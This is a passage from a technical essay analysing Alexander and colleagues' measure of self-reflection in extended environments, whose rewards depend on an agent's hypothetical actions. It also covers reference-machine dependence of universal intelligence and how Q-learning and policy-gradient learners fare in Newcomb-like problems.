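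The steps of the argument support different senses of self-modelling. The dependence of outputs on hypothetical actions shows only that a high scorer needs a suitable policy, and the theorem about impossible histories shows no more than this. The step about randomness supports the stronger form of the recoverable-information sense, at least when the agent's disposition varies. To predict the rewards in the table of bare rooms, an agent needs something in its memory or calculations that varies with what it would do at a button, though it might treat this as a fact about the rooms rather than about itself.

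The step about attention comes closest to an explicit self-model, because attending to something suggests learning about it and acting on what one learns. But this step is a generalisation from cases where the outputs depend on something outside the agent. For example, a runner on an ordinary obstacle course has to learn where the buttons are. An agent in an extended environment already has its policy, and that policy can be right even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

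Here, "self-reflective" means only that an agent acts partly on considerations of its own hypothetical behaviour. This takes more than a suitable policy, but not necessarily a separate component. Concluding that the agent has an explicit self-model would require the further premise that agents have no other way, or no other practical way, of getting the right hypothetical actions in enough environments.

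### The strongest case for self-reflection

Some environments make that premise much more plausible. In Self Recognition, the agent judges whether statements about what it would do on seeing a given observation are true. Suppose that half of the statements are true, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that always answers "true" averages 0. An agent that answers every statement correctly has in effect described its own policy, as far as the statements cover it. Good performance in this environment therefore guarantees that information about the agent's policy can be recovered from its answers, without inspecting its program.

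Good performance doesn't quite guarantee an explicit self-model. If the same statements keep recurring and the agent's behaviour is stable, a Q-learner could use the rewards to learn each answer separately. This stops working if new statements keep arriving or if changes in the agent's behaviour make old answers out of date. The obvious method then is for the agent to run its own decision procedure on the hypothetical observation and report the result, which amounts to having and using an explicit self-model.

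Self-knowledge can also help an agent deal with others that resemble it. In another library environment, the agent plays a sequence-prediction game against a copy of itself, so predicting the opponent means predicting what it would do in the opponent's place. In the preprint, Alexander and colleagues extended this idea to evolution by assuming that living things have roughly the same policies as their recent ancestors. On this assumption, an organism that deals with its relatives is approximately in an extended environment, and the approximation is better for closer relatives. A person might do better with other people by considering "What would I do in this other person's position?"

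*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea mathematically. If other agents are trying to predict an agent's behaviour, it has to account for their beliefs about it in order to model them accurately, which gives it a reason to model itself. The agents in the paper predict their own actions as well as their future percepts. This lets them reason about others that run similar algorithms, and cooperate in ways that standard agents, which treat themselves as separate from their environment, cannot. This is good evidence that self-prediction can be valuable, though the benefit also depends on how the agents reason about one another.

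The requirement of good *average* performance can also strengthen the case, because a disposition that does well in one environment may do badly in another. In a version of Tempting Button with every reward multiplied by −1, always pushing averages +0.5 and never pushing averages −0.5. An agent that avoids buttons out of habit averages +0.5 in the original and −0.5 in the reversed version, so its overall average is 0 if the two carry equal weight. To do well in both, an agent has to adjust its disposition to the environment, using rewards like those in the four bare rooms as evidence. An agent that knows what it would have done at a button needs only a few such rewards to tell the two versions apart.

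The agent could also tell them apart more slowly. It could avoid every button for 1,000 turns, push every button for the next 1,000, and then keep whichever rule earned more. It would need to remember which rule it was following and what each had earned, but it would never have to work out, in a room without a button, what it would do if there were one.

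## Over which environments is the average taken?

An agent with a fixed habit gains as much in Tempting Button as it loses in the reversed version only if the two carry equal weight. The weights therefore help to determine which agents do well. In the journal version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues set the weights by defining *universal self-reflection intelligence*, written Υext:

Υext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

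This is Legg and Hutter's formula, with K for complexity and V for total reward as before, except that the sum runs over all well-behaved computable extended environments μ.

### What the definition admits

The agent must be computable, because a computable environment can simulate an agent only if it is given a program for that agent. Alexander and colleagues could have covered other agents by giving the reference machine an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. They left this out to keep the mathematics simple.

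Υext measures policies rather than code because the average includes only environments that respond identically to all programs that compute the same policy. An environment can meet this condition by running the program on various histories and using only the resulting actions. An environment that rewards agents for having a program shorter than 1,000 bits doesn't qualify, since padding a short program past that length with useless instructions would change the reward but not the actions.

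The environment must also be well-behaved, meaning that every computable agent's total reward in it exists and lies between −1 and 1. An environment that gives rewards of 1 and −1 alternately has no total, because the running sum never settles. The reference machine is *prefix-free* (no valid program is the beginning of another), which keeps the sum of all the weights finite. This finite sum and the limit on total rewards make Υext a definite number for every computable agent. Scores can be negative, unlike in Legg and Hutter's measure, where total rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

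Tempting Button, Ignore Rewards and the other examples are not well-behaved as they stand, because they give a reward of 1 or −1 every turn forever. Alexander and colleagues note that suitable discounting would fix this. One way is to multiply the reward on turn n by (1 − γ)γ^(n−1), with γ between 0 and 1, so that rewards of 1 every turn add up to exactly 1. The choice of γ greatly affects a learner's score. With γ = 0.5, the first ten turns account for 99.9% of the possible total, so an agent that needs a thousand turns to find the right behaviour gets almost nothing for finding it. With γ = 0.9999, the first ten turns account for only 0.1%.

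### Ordinary skill counts too

Ordinary environments of the kind Legg and Hutter used also count as extended ones, so the sum includes them, and an agent can raise its Υext by getting better at them. In the 2021 preprint, Alexander and colleagues described an earlier form of the measure as apparently capturing "both intelligence and self-reflection ability". In the January 2022 revision, they changed "apparently" to "possibly".

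Suppose ordinary environments have 0.8 of the total weight and environments that depend on the agent's policy have 0.2. An agent could then do well on average while doing poorly in the environments that depend on its policy.

| Agent | Ordinary environments | Policy-dependent environments | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

Agent A ranks higher, although it gains nothing on average in the environments meant to test self-reflection. Agent B would overtake it if the policy-dependent share rose above 0.25.

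Removing the ordinary environments from the sum would not solve the problem. If we added a reward of 0.001 to an ordinary maze for agents that would turn left in a room that doesn't exist, the maze would depend on the agent's policy and so would stay in the sum. But an agent's score in it would still depend almost entirely on how well it gets through the maze.

### Why not weight all environments equally?

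Environments can be weighted equally only if there are finitely many. Even then, equal weights lead to a *no-free-lunch theorem*, under which all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose a game lasts two turns, the actions are a and b, and each action brings a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose also that we weight every possible rule for assigning rewards equally. Whatever the agent does first, half of the rules give it a reward of 1. Of the rules that give 1 for playing a first, half give 1 for playing a again and half give 0, so the agent can't use the first reward to predict the second. Every agent therefore averages a total reward of 1.

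The result is the same if the rewards can also depend on the policy. There are more rules, but for each policy, half of them still give a reward of 1 on each turn. Under equal weights, an agent therefore gains nothing from considering its own hypothetical actions or from learning of any kind.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) adapts Legg and Hutter's measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proves a no-free-lunch result for that version. It also shows that the original measure can be unbiased only if the choice of universal Turing machine is constrained. Both results later appeared in a journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

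The preprints' test gives each of its 25 environments a weight of 1/25. Alexander and colleagues point out that every other environment has a weight of 0, so the weighting is far from uniform and the theorems about the problems with equal weighting don't apply.

### The choice of reference machine

Weighting environments by simplicity avoids the no-free-lunch result by favouring some environments over others, but the choice of reference machine determines which ones count as simple. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Alexander observes that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet an agent's Legg–Hutter score depends almost completely on those with a complexity of 100 or less.

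A compiler lets a program for one machine run on another, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant c, however complex the environment is (the invariance theorem). The weights can still change a lot, because they are exponential in K. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an environment's weight can grow by a factor of at most 4^c, once the weights on each machine are scaled to add up to 1. If c is 10 bits, this limit is about a million.

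Building a machine that favours one particular environment is easy. On the new machine, the one-bit program 0 runs that environment, and every program from the old machine gets an eleven-bit prefix that starts with 1. The favoured environment now has a weight of at least 1/2, and each old program has 1/2,048 of its previous weight. If the old weights added up to at most 1, the favoured environment outweighs all the others together by at least 1,024 to 1.

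The necessity claim has no definite truth value until someone chooses a machine, because that choice determines which environments are favoured. Suppose the favoured environment gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for as long as the agent plays a, and no further reward once it plays anything else. An agent that always plays a then gets close to the highest possible Υext without any self-reflection, so the claim is false. If the favoured environment is instead a discounted version of Self Recognition, in which the agent must answer questions about what it would do on seeing various observations, the claim is much more plausible, because only agents that usually answer correctly can score well.

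Leike and Hutter had already proved a result of this kind for Legg and Hutter's measure in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable policy, even "do nothing", the weights can be chosen so that the policy's score is as close as one likes to the highest possible. Their proof uses an environment that behaves like a weighted mixture of all the others while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. With nearly all the weight on this environment, the agent benefits from departing only when it can expect very little reward from following the policy.

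Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a given set of weights, can score close to the lowest possible under other weights, though it has the highest possible score under its own. Legg and Hutter had wanted the definition in *Universal Intelligence* to be objective as well as formal, but Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

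The usual defence of simplicity weights comes from the theory of prediction, where the choice of machine also matters. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a string of zeros, which is simpler to continue with zeros on a "natural" machine but with ones on a "gruesome" machine. Defenders reply that predictors based on different machines converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. This reply doesn't help Υext, because its weights are not beliefs that an agent revises, so an environment with 99.9% of the weight keeps it however long the agent plays.

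The reply also doesn't always hold for agents that act, since they see only the results of what they try. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI with a bad set of weights may never come to act optimally, although extra exploration can help. Adding exploration would change the agent but leave the weights in the measure unchanged.

### The search for a natural machine

If some reference machines were natural and the rest contrived, we could set the contrived ones aside. Alexander and colleagues appeal to this idea when they call the machine in their own proof unreasonable, but they add that nobody knows what it means for a reference machine to be natural.

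Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to find a neutral distribution over universal machines. He let the machines simulate one another, with shorter compilers making a simulation more likely, and hoped the process would settle into a stable distribution. No stable distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard.

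*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over machines instead of picking one. But averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of weightings as using them singly, so it doesn't single out a natural weighting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out, and account separately for translating from their own preferred languages. Such an agreement would make scores comparable, but it would not show that the agreed machine gives policy-dependent environments the weight that the necessity claim needs.

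The freedom to choose a machine may also be an advantage. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. Someone who wanted to measure self-reflection could likewise pick a machine that favours environments like Self Recognition. But the link between a high score and self-reflection would then come largely from the choice of machine, so it would not be a finding about extended environments in general.

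### An agent that always does the same thing

Even with a natural machine, many simple extended environments reward agents that ignore all their input. In Ignore Rewards and Reverse History, for example, if an agent always plays a, its copy also plays a whatever the altered history contains. The agent therefore matches its copy every time and earns 1 for every action.

Incentivize Learning Rate compares the agent with a copy that has half its learning rate. An agent that always plays a doesn't learn, so it again earns 1 for every action, provided that changing its nominal learning rate doesn't change its behaviour. It also earns 1 for every action in Limited Memory and False Memories, which reward the agent for matching a copy with an altered history, because a policy that ignores history always matches such a copy.

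So an agent can do well in any one of these environments without self-reflection. The claim about averages could still be true, since an agent that always plays a will do badly wherever b is the right action. But an agent that only repeats itself would score highly on a test made up of such environments. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that obviously unintelligent agents can do well in very simple environments by "dumb luck".

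### Pairing each environment with its opposite

No program can compute Υ or Υext. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a program can only approach Υ in the limit. In their preprints, Alexander and colleagues therefore used 25 environments as a rough substitute. To account for blind luck, they ran each agent in every environment and in its opposite, which is the same environment with all rewards multiplied by −1.

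An agent that always takes action a earns 1 for every action in Ignore Rewards and −1 for every action in its opposite, so its net score is 0. The scores cancel in every pair for any agent that ignores its rewards, because it acts the same way when their signs change. Its copies do too, so the hypothetical actions are the same in both environments. Alexander and colleagues add the condition that such an agent must be semi-deterministic, since otherwise its random choices might differ between the two runs.

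Alexander and Hutter worked out the theory behind this for ordinary environments. They define the *dual* of an agent as one that acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. The dual of an environment swaps rewards and punishments. If an agent earns a total of r in an environment, its dual earns −r in the dual environment.

They then call a reference machine *symmetric* if every environment has the same K as its dual. To construct one, they take any suitable machine and require every program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets whether rewards are read normally or reversed. Each environment and its dual then have programs of equal length. On a symmetric machine, the universal intelligence, Υ, of an agent's dual is the negative of the agent's own. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its Υ equals its own negative and must be 0.

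An agent that earns 1 in an environment and −1 in its opposite nets 0 only if the two have equal weights. If K is 10 for the first and 13 for the second, the agent nets 1/1,024 − 1/8,192, or about 0.0009. The published definition of Υext allows rewards of either sign, so the sum already includes the opposites, but the definition doesn't require a symmetric machine. It therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that ignores rewards will score 0.

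### What the pairs still let through

Pairing each environment with its opposite rules out agents that ignore rewards, but not all agents that ignore their own behaviour. In the preprints, Alexander and colleagues also tested an agent called Simple, which plays the first available action that has never led to a punishment on the current observation. The results below show how Simple does in Ignore Rewards and its opposite when action a is listed before action b.

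| Turn | Ignore Rewards: agent / copy | Reward | Opposite: agent / copy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a / a | 1 | a / a | −1 |
| 2 | a / a | 1 | b / a | 1 |
| 3 | a / a | 1 | b / a | 1 |

In the opposite environment, Simple switches to b after one punishment. The copy's history contains no punishments, so the copy keeps playing a. From then on their actions differ, which the opposite environment rewards. Over 100 actions, Simple earns 100 in the original environment and 98 in the opposite one.

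It does equally well in Reverse History and its opposite. When the history runs backwards, the punishment comes before a instead of after it, so the copy has no reason to give up a. Simple keeps a record of which actions have led to punishment, and never considers what it would do in any other situation. (It nets 0 in the pair based on Incentivize Learning Rate, because it has no learning rate to change and so always matches its copy.)

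The pairs can also penalise agents that do know themselves. Suppose an agent has a perfect self-model and answers every question in Self Recognition correctly, but ignores its rewards. In the opposite environment, it loses a point for each correct answer, so its net score across the pair is 0. To do well in both, it must learn from its rewards that wrong answers score better in the opposite environment, and then give them. Self-knowledge helps it do this, but the pair also tests whether it learns from reward.

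Alexander and Hutter discuss a similar case, a person who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. That is as hard as getting every question right, so they regard the absolute value of the score as an equally valid measure. This measure would credit an agent that consistently gets the questions about itself wrong, but the agent with the perfect self-model would still score 0.

### What the necessity claim needs from the weights

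The necessity claim requires a threshold for good performance that no agent can reach without considering its hypothetical actions. In the invented example, if agent A doesn't consider its hypothetical actions, the threshold must be above its score of 0.72. But agent B would then fail too, even though it does much better than A in the policy-dependent environments. For a threshold to pass B and fail A, those environments must get more than a quarter of the weight.

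A symmetric machine would prevent agents from succeeding by blind repetition, but the average must still give substantial weight to policy-dependent environments where rules like Simple's fail. A version of Self Recognition that keeps presenting new questions is a plausible candidate. At least one agent that considers its hypothetical actions must also be able to reach the threshold, or the claim would be true only because no agent does well.

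Alexander and colleagues do not show that any particular reference machine satisfies these conditions. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander had doubted that anyone would prove a substantial, uncontrived property of Legg and Hutter's measure. He expected that any property someone did prove would either depend on the specific choices in the definition or be so general that it was weak. The symmetry theorem depends on a special choice of machine, and a proof of the necessity claim would probably need one too.

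## How do ordinary learning algorithms fare in these environments?

If good performance requires self-reflection, learning algorithms that never consider their own hypothetical actions should do badly. Alexander and colleagues tried four standard algorithms in Tempting Button, where an agent gains a point for pushing a button but, in every room without a button, loses a point if it would have pushed one. They ran each algorithm for 100,000 turns and repeated each run with five random seeds.

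Q-learning is the table method described earlier, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO use a network to store the probability of each action, and they raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
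| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the rules. An agent that pushes the same fraction q of real and hypothetical buttons earns an average of 0.5 − q per turn. Never pushing would have earned 0.5 per turn, and pushing each button with probability 0.5 would have earned 0.

The Q-learner's settings include ε = 0.9, which the preprint doesn't explain. If this means the agent takes its best-valued action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random between two actions, a Q-learner that always prefers pushing will push 95% of the time and average −0.45. That is almost exactly its score, so it seems to have learned to push as often as its settings allowed.

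PPO lost less, but it still did worse than a coin flip. Its five runs had similar scores (the standard error is 0.008), so its score can't be an average of runs that learned to push and runs that learned not to. Because the score is averaged over the whole run, it doesn't show whether PPO pushed three-quarters of the buttons throughout or changed how often it pushed.

### Why a Q-learner comes to push

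Suppose all the entries in a Q-learner's table start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. At a button, the agent pushes and receives 1, so the entry for pushing rises to 0.1. At another button it tries not pushing and receives −1, which lowers that entry.
2. Pushing now has the higher entry, so the agent pushes at most buttons.
3. The environment's copy has had the same training, so it would push too. Rooms without a button therefore start to cost a point.
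4. The agent charges each loss to whatever it did on the bare floor. All the bare-floor entries sink together, and no action there looks better than another.
5. Any room may lead to a bare one, so the entries for pushing and not pushing sink as well. If the agent still tries both now and then, they sink by the same amount, and pushing keeps its lead.

The true action values below, calculated with a discount of γ = 0.9 and rooms that come up at random, show how large that lead is.

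| Situation and action | If the agent never pushes | If the agent always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Button, push | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Button, don't push | 3.5 | −5.5 |
| Bare floor, any action | 5.5 | −5.5 |

Every value is far higher for the agent that never pushes. But a learner's table holds estimates for the policy it currently follows, so the learner compares actions within one column, not across columns. In both columns, the value of pushing is 2 higher than the value of not pushing.

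A2C and PPO have the same difficulty for a different reason. Pushing a button always brings 2 points more than leaving it alone, so both algorithms raise the probability of pushing. Their updates ignore how that change affects the bare rooms, because in an ordinary environment it would not affect them.

Reversing the rewards doesn't help these learners. In the opposite of Tempting Button, pushing a real button costs a point and leaving it alone earns one, so a learner stops pushing. But the bare rooms now reward agents that would push a button if there were one, so this learner loses a point in each. A learner that follows the button rewards ends up near −0.5 in both versions, while an agent that ignores rewards scores a total of 0 across the two. Alexander and colleagues are right, at least for this pair of environments, that ordinary learning isn't enough.

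### The test on 25 environments

The preprints' broader test produced very different results. Alexander and colleagues ran each agent for 100,000 turns in each of 25 environments and in the opposite of each, again with five seeds. They used an ordinary laptop. For A2C, PPO and DQN, they kept the default settings of a public software library except for the random seed and one DQN setting, which they changed so that DQN would start learning at once.

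| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Random: acts at random | 0.000 |
| Constant: always takes the same action | 0.000 |
| Simple: takes the first action never yet punished on the current observation | 0.757 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 |
| DQN | 0.517 |
| A2C | 0.615 |
| PPO | 0.070 |

Random and Constant score 0, as the pairing with opposites is meant to ensure. Alexander and colleagues warn against ranking the learning algorithms by these scores. Each name covers a family of agents with different settings, and the differences in score probably reflect how well the default settings suit the library.

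Three of the four learners scored above 0.5, although nothing in their design refers to hypothetical actions. Ignore Rewards shows how a Q-learner can do this. The environment always trains the copy with a reward of 0, so the copy's table, which starts at 0, never changes. If the program breaks ties in a fixed order, the copy always favours the first action. Apart from exploration, the agent is then in an ordinary environment where the first action earns 1 and any other action loses 1, which a Q-learner solves easily. The opposite environment is just as easy to learn, since only the first action loses a point.

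Simple had the highest score. Some of its lead over the Q-learner probably comes from never exploring. When one of two actions earns 1 and the other −1, a Q-learner that chooses at random 10% of the time picks the wrong action on 5% of turns, so it averages 0.9 at best.

Simple does poorly in both Tempting Button and its opposite version, averaging −0.5 in each. Tempting Button never punishes a push at a real button, so Simple soon pushes every time. In the opposite version, it learns to leave buttons alone. If the overall score is the plain average of the 50 runs, Simple must have averaged about 0.81 on the other 24 pairs.

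### What Simple's score does to the necessity claim

Alexander and colleagues reply that Simple does well because the library is unsophisticated. They chose the environments for their theoretical interest and were not trying to build an optimal test. In the January 2022 revision, they repeated the scores without the row for Constant and shortened their reply.

The reply is partly fair, because the necessity claim concerns an average over a vast range of environments, and 25 small programs may not represent that range. But the preprints used the claim to justify reading the scores as estimates of self-reflection. If they were, an agent that follows a one-line rule would be the most self-reflective in the table. A score of 0.757 on this test therefore can't be evidence of self-reflection, and the lower scores of DQN and A2C can't be either.

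If 0.757 is too low to count as doing well, then no unmodified agent in the test does well, because every learner in the table scored lower. In that case the test could not show what doing well requires.

Calling the environments unsophisticated is also a weaker defence than it seems, because the ideal average gives the most weight to environments with the shortest programs. If short programs tend to resemble those in the library, which depends on the reference machine, rules like Simple's will do well on the ideal average too.

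The January revision proposed a harder test in which the agent plays an Atari game with two joysticks that have identical effects. The environment would penalise the agent for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been zero. Alexander and colleagues ran a version of this test in the journal paper, using CartPole instead of Atari. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes each, with ten seeds, and published the learning curves. They wrote that a player would apparently need both skill at the game and enough self-reflection to avoid the penalties.

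But an agent that learns to balance the pole and always uses the first joystick never gets a penalty, because its copy always uses that joystick too. The added game screens out agents that can't balance a pole, but it doesn't make the choice of joystick harder.

All these scores date from 2021 and 2022, and nobody appears to have published results for newer algorithms on the library. The scores are evidence about the specific programs and settings tested. But the explanation of why a learner comes to push doesn't depend on when the tests were run, because it follows from how the learner assigns credit for its rewards.

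### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues studied this kind of failure in general. They began with the standard model of an ordinary environment, a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a *Newcomb-like decision process*, both may also depend directly on the agent's policy π:

next state = T(s, a, π), reward = R(s, a, s′, π).

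A policy here gives a probability for each action in each state, whereas Alexander and colleagues' policies give a single action for each history. Rewards must be bounded, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ below 1. T and R must also be defined for actions the policy never takes, so that we can ask what would happen if it took them.

Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company lets each car choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving may look clearly better in the resulting data. But if every car of that type drove carefully and everyone knew it, other drivers might start cutting in front of it. The trial measures the effect of a careful day and misses the effect of being known as a careful car. (Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly like this,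 since much of a car's surroundings responds only to what it does.)

Most of their results are for *continuous* processes, where a small change in the policy makes only a small change in T and R. They consider this realistic because even an environment that has the agent's source code may have to estimate the agent's action probabilities by running the code many times. These estimates change smoothly with the policy.

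The learners considered here keep a value for each action in each state and choose actions by one of two common rules. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the best-valued action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. A *softmax* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly among the actions, and as the temperature falls it chooses the best-valued action more often.

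The main theorem has two conditions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that its chance of taking an action whose estimated value is clearly below the best shrinks to zero.
- Its values are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to some π, its values converge to the true values under π.

If an agent that meets both conditions converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. If the agent settled on a policy π that kept taking an action that is worse than another when the agent follows π, its values would eventually reflect the difference. A greedy agent would then drop the worse action, so it would not have settled on π. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two of its close relatives have accurate values in the limit in any continuous process, provided they try every action in every state infinitely often and use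 suitable learning rates.

With random rooms, Tempting Button fits this setting, and its ratifiable policy is to push every button. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the runs reported above, because the Q-learner used fixed learning and exploration rates. It also doesn't cover A2C or PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

Without the requirement of endless exploration, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker condition, that all the actions the final policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that takes a single action in each state meets this condition, including the policy of never pushing. A Q-learner that starts with a very low value for pushing and never explores will never push, and will receive a reward of 0.5 a turn. It outscores all four algorithms in Tempting Button because it never learns the reward for pushing.

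### Good and bad ratifiable policies

Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy, but that policy need not be good. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which the agent and an opponent using the same policy each choose a or b. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable, and so is always choosing b, because an agent whose opponent always chooses b would get nothing by choosing a. A learner can therefore settle on always choosing b, which earns half the available reward. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and earns only 2/3 on average.

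The loss can be far greater. In another of their examples there are two actions, and p is the probability that the policy takes the first. The expected rewards are

first action: 1 − 100(p − ½)²

second action: −100(p − ½)²

The first action always gives 1 more reward than the second, so the only ratifiable policy takes it every time and earns 1 − 25 = −24. The best policy takes the first action only 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.5, because this keeps p close to ½. A greedy learner with accurate values can't settle on this policy, because it would always choose the first action.

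In other cases the ratifiable policy is the best one. When a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows its policy, its best policy is to play each move with equal probability, and some value-based learners learn to do this.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may also fail to converge. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem from philosophy, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses a city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't, so staying with probability p earns 20p(1 − p) on average. The best policy is to stay half the time, which earns 5 on average, and this is also the only ratifiable policy.

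An ε-greedy agent can't follow that policy because it always favours one city. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there and the value of staying falls. An occasional trip to Aleppo then earns 10, so the agent comes to favour Aleppo, where the same thing happens. Over many rounds it might visit each city about half the time, as the best policy does, but Death responds to its current policy, which always strongly favours one city. If the agent explores 1% of the time, it averages about 0.2 a round instead of 5.

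Softmax agents can mix their actions, and in experiments they often settle on a stable policy. Bell and colleagues tested a version of the problem in which going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran softmax agents at least 20,000 times for each of many cooling schedules, with 5,000 rounds per run. The agents reliably reached this mixture if their temperature fell slowly enough.

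Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly doesn't always make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. When a softmax agent is close to that policy, however, its rewards lead it away again. Bell and colleagues proved that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

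Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. In their runs, ε-greedy agents cycled through the moves with longer and longer periods, and softmax agents also seemed not to converge, but they have no proof. Choosing evenly among the moves averages −3 per round. Always playing rock averages 0, because the opponent then always plays rock too and every round is a draw. But no learner covered by the theorem can settle on always playing rock, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock.

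### Newcomb's problem with a shared draw

These results seem to conflict with Alexander and colleagues' finding that standard learners quickly come to take only the opaque box in their version of Newcomb's problem. (The 2021 preprint gives no scores.)

In that version, the copy that fills the opaque box has the same training as the agent. It also uses the same random numbers, because agents in the library must be semi-deterministic. When the agent explores by taking both boxes, its copy does too, so the opaque box is empty. The agent therefore never takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full, which is the outcome that would favour taking both.

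### Newcomb's problem with separate draws

Bell and colleagues' predictor has access to the agent's probabilities but not to the action it samples. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and the agent then chooses independently. In their version, the full opaque box is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. The average rewards are as follows.

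| Chance of taking one box (p) | When the agent takes one box | When the agent takes both | Policy's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the overall average, 5 + 5p, rises with p, the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to always take one box. Because the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, a learner that meets the theorem's conditions can converge only to that policy, which earns half as much as the best one.

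Such a learner may not converge, so it won't necessarily end up taking both boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy agent explores 1% of the time and values each action at the average reward it has brought so far. After taking one box for a long time, it values that action at about 9.9. The first time it tries taking both boxes, it probably gets a reward of 15, so it switches to taking both.

| Takes both boxes | Policy at the time favours | Typical reward | Average for both boxes |
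|---|---|---|---|
| First time | one box | 15 | 15 |
| Second time | both boxes | 5 | 10 |
| Third time | both boxes | 5 | 8.3 |

The agent then goes back to taking one box for another hundred rounds or so, until its next experiment starts another brief switch to both. It takes one box about 98% of the time and earns close to 10 a round. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent's policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues' separate conditions on long-run action frequencies allow this pattern. An agent that starts by favouring both boxes is likely to keep taking both, because it usually gets nothing when it tries one.

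A single calculation covers both versions of the problem. Suppose that in a fraction s of rounds the copy uses the agent's own random draw, and in the rest it makes a separate draw with the same probabilities. With Nozick's payoffs, the average advantage of taking one box is then

$1,000,000 × s − $1,000.

The agent's probability p cancels out. With s = 1, as in Alexander and colleagues' program, taking one box earns $999,000 more than taking both. With s = 0, as in Bell and colleagues' version, taking both earns $1,000 more. Taking one box is better when the agent and its copy share more than one draw in a thousand, or more than half with Bell and colleagues' payoffs. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough to model the problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

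Both versions use the same learning rule, and the agent has no self-model in either. The learner does well when its action reliably matches the copy's, because its records then contain the reward for each choice when the copy makes the same one. When the two actions are drawn separately, the learner can't settle on taking one box even if it knows p exactly, because taking both gives a higher reward at every value of p.

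Newer work changes how the agent decides. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the option whose worst result across them is best. The agent found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem and outperformed agents based on classical decision theories. The program is a proof of concept that handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, so the result doesn't extend to the library's environments, where histories matter.

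The library's agents and copies also share random draws in Tempting Button, but sharing doesn't help there either. When the floor is bare, the copy responds to a button that the agent can't see, so the agent's records still lack the comparison it would need.

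## Does making an agent check its own past choices help?

If self-reflection is what ordinary learners lack in extended environments, adding some to a learner should raise its score. Alexander and colleagues tried this with a transformation they call the *reality check*. It turns any agent π into a new agent, π_RC, that reviews the actions recorded in its history before it acts:

- If every recorded action is the one π_RC would have taken at that point, it acts as π would.
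- If any recorded action differs, it takes π(⟨x₁⟩), the action π would take on the first percept alone.

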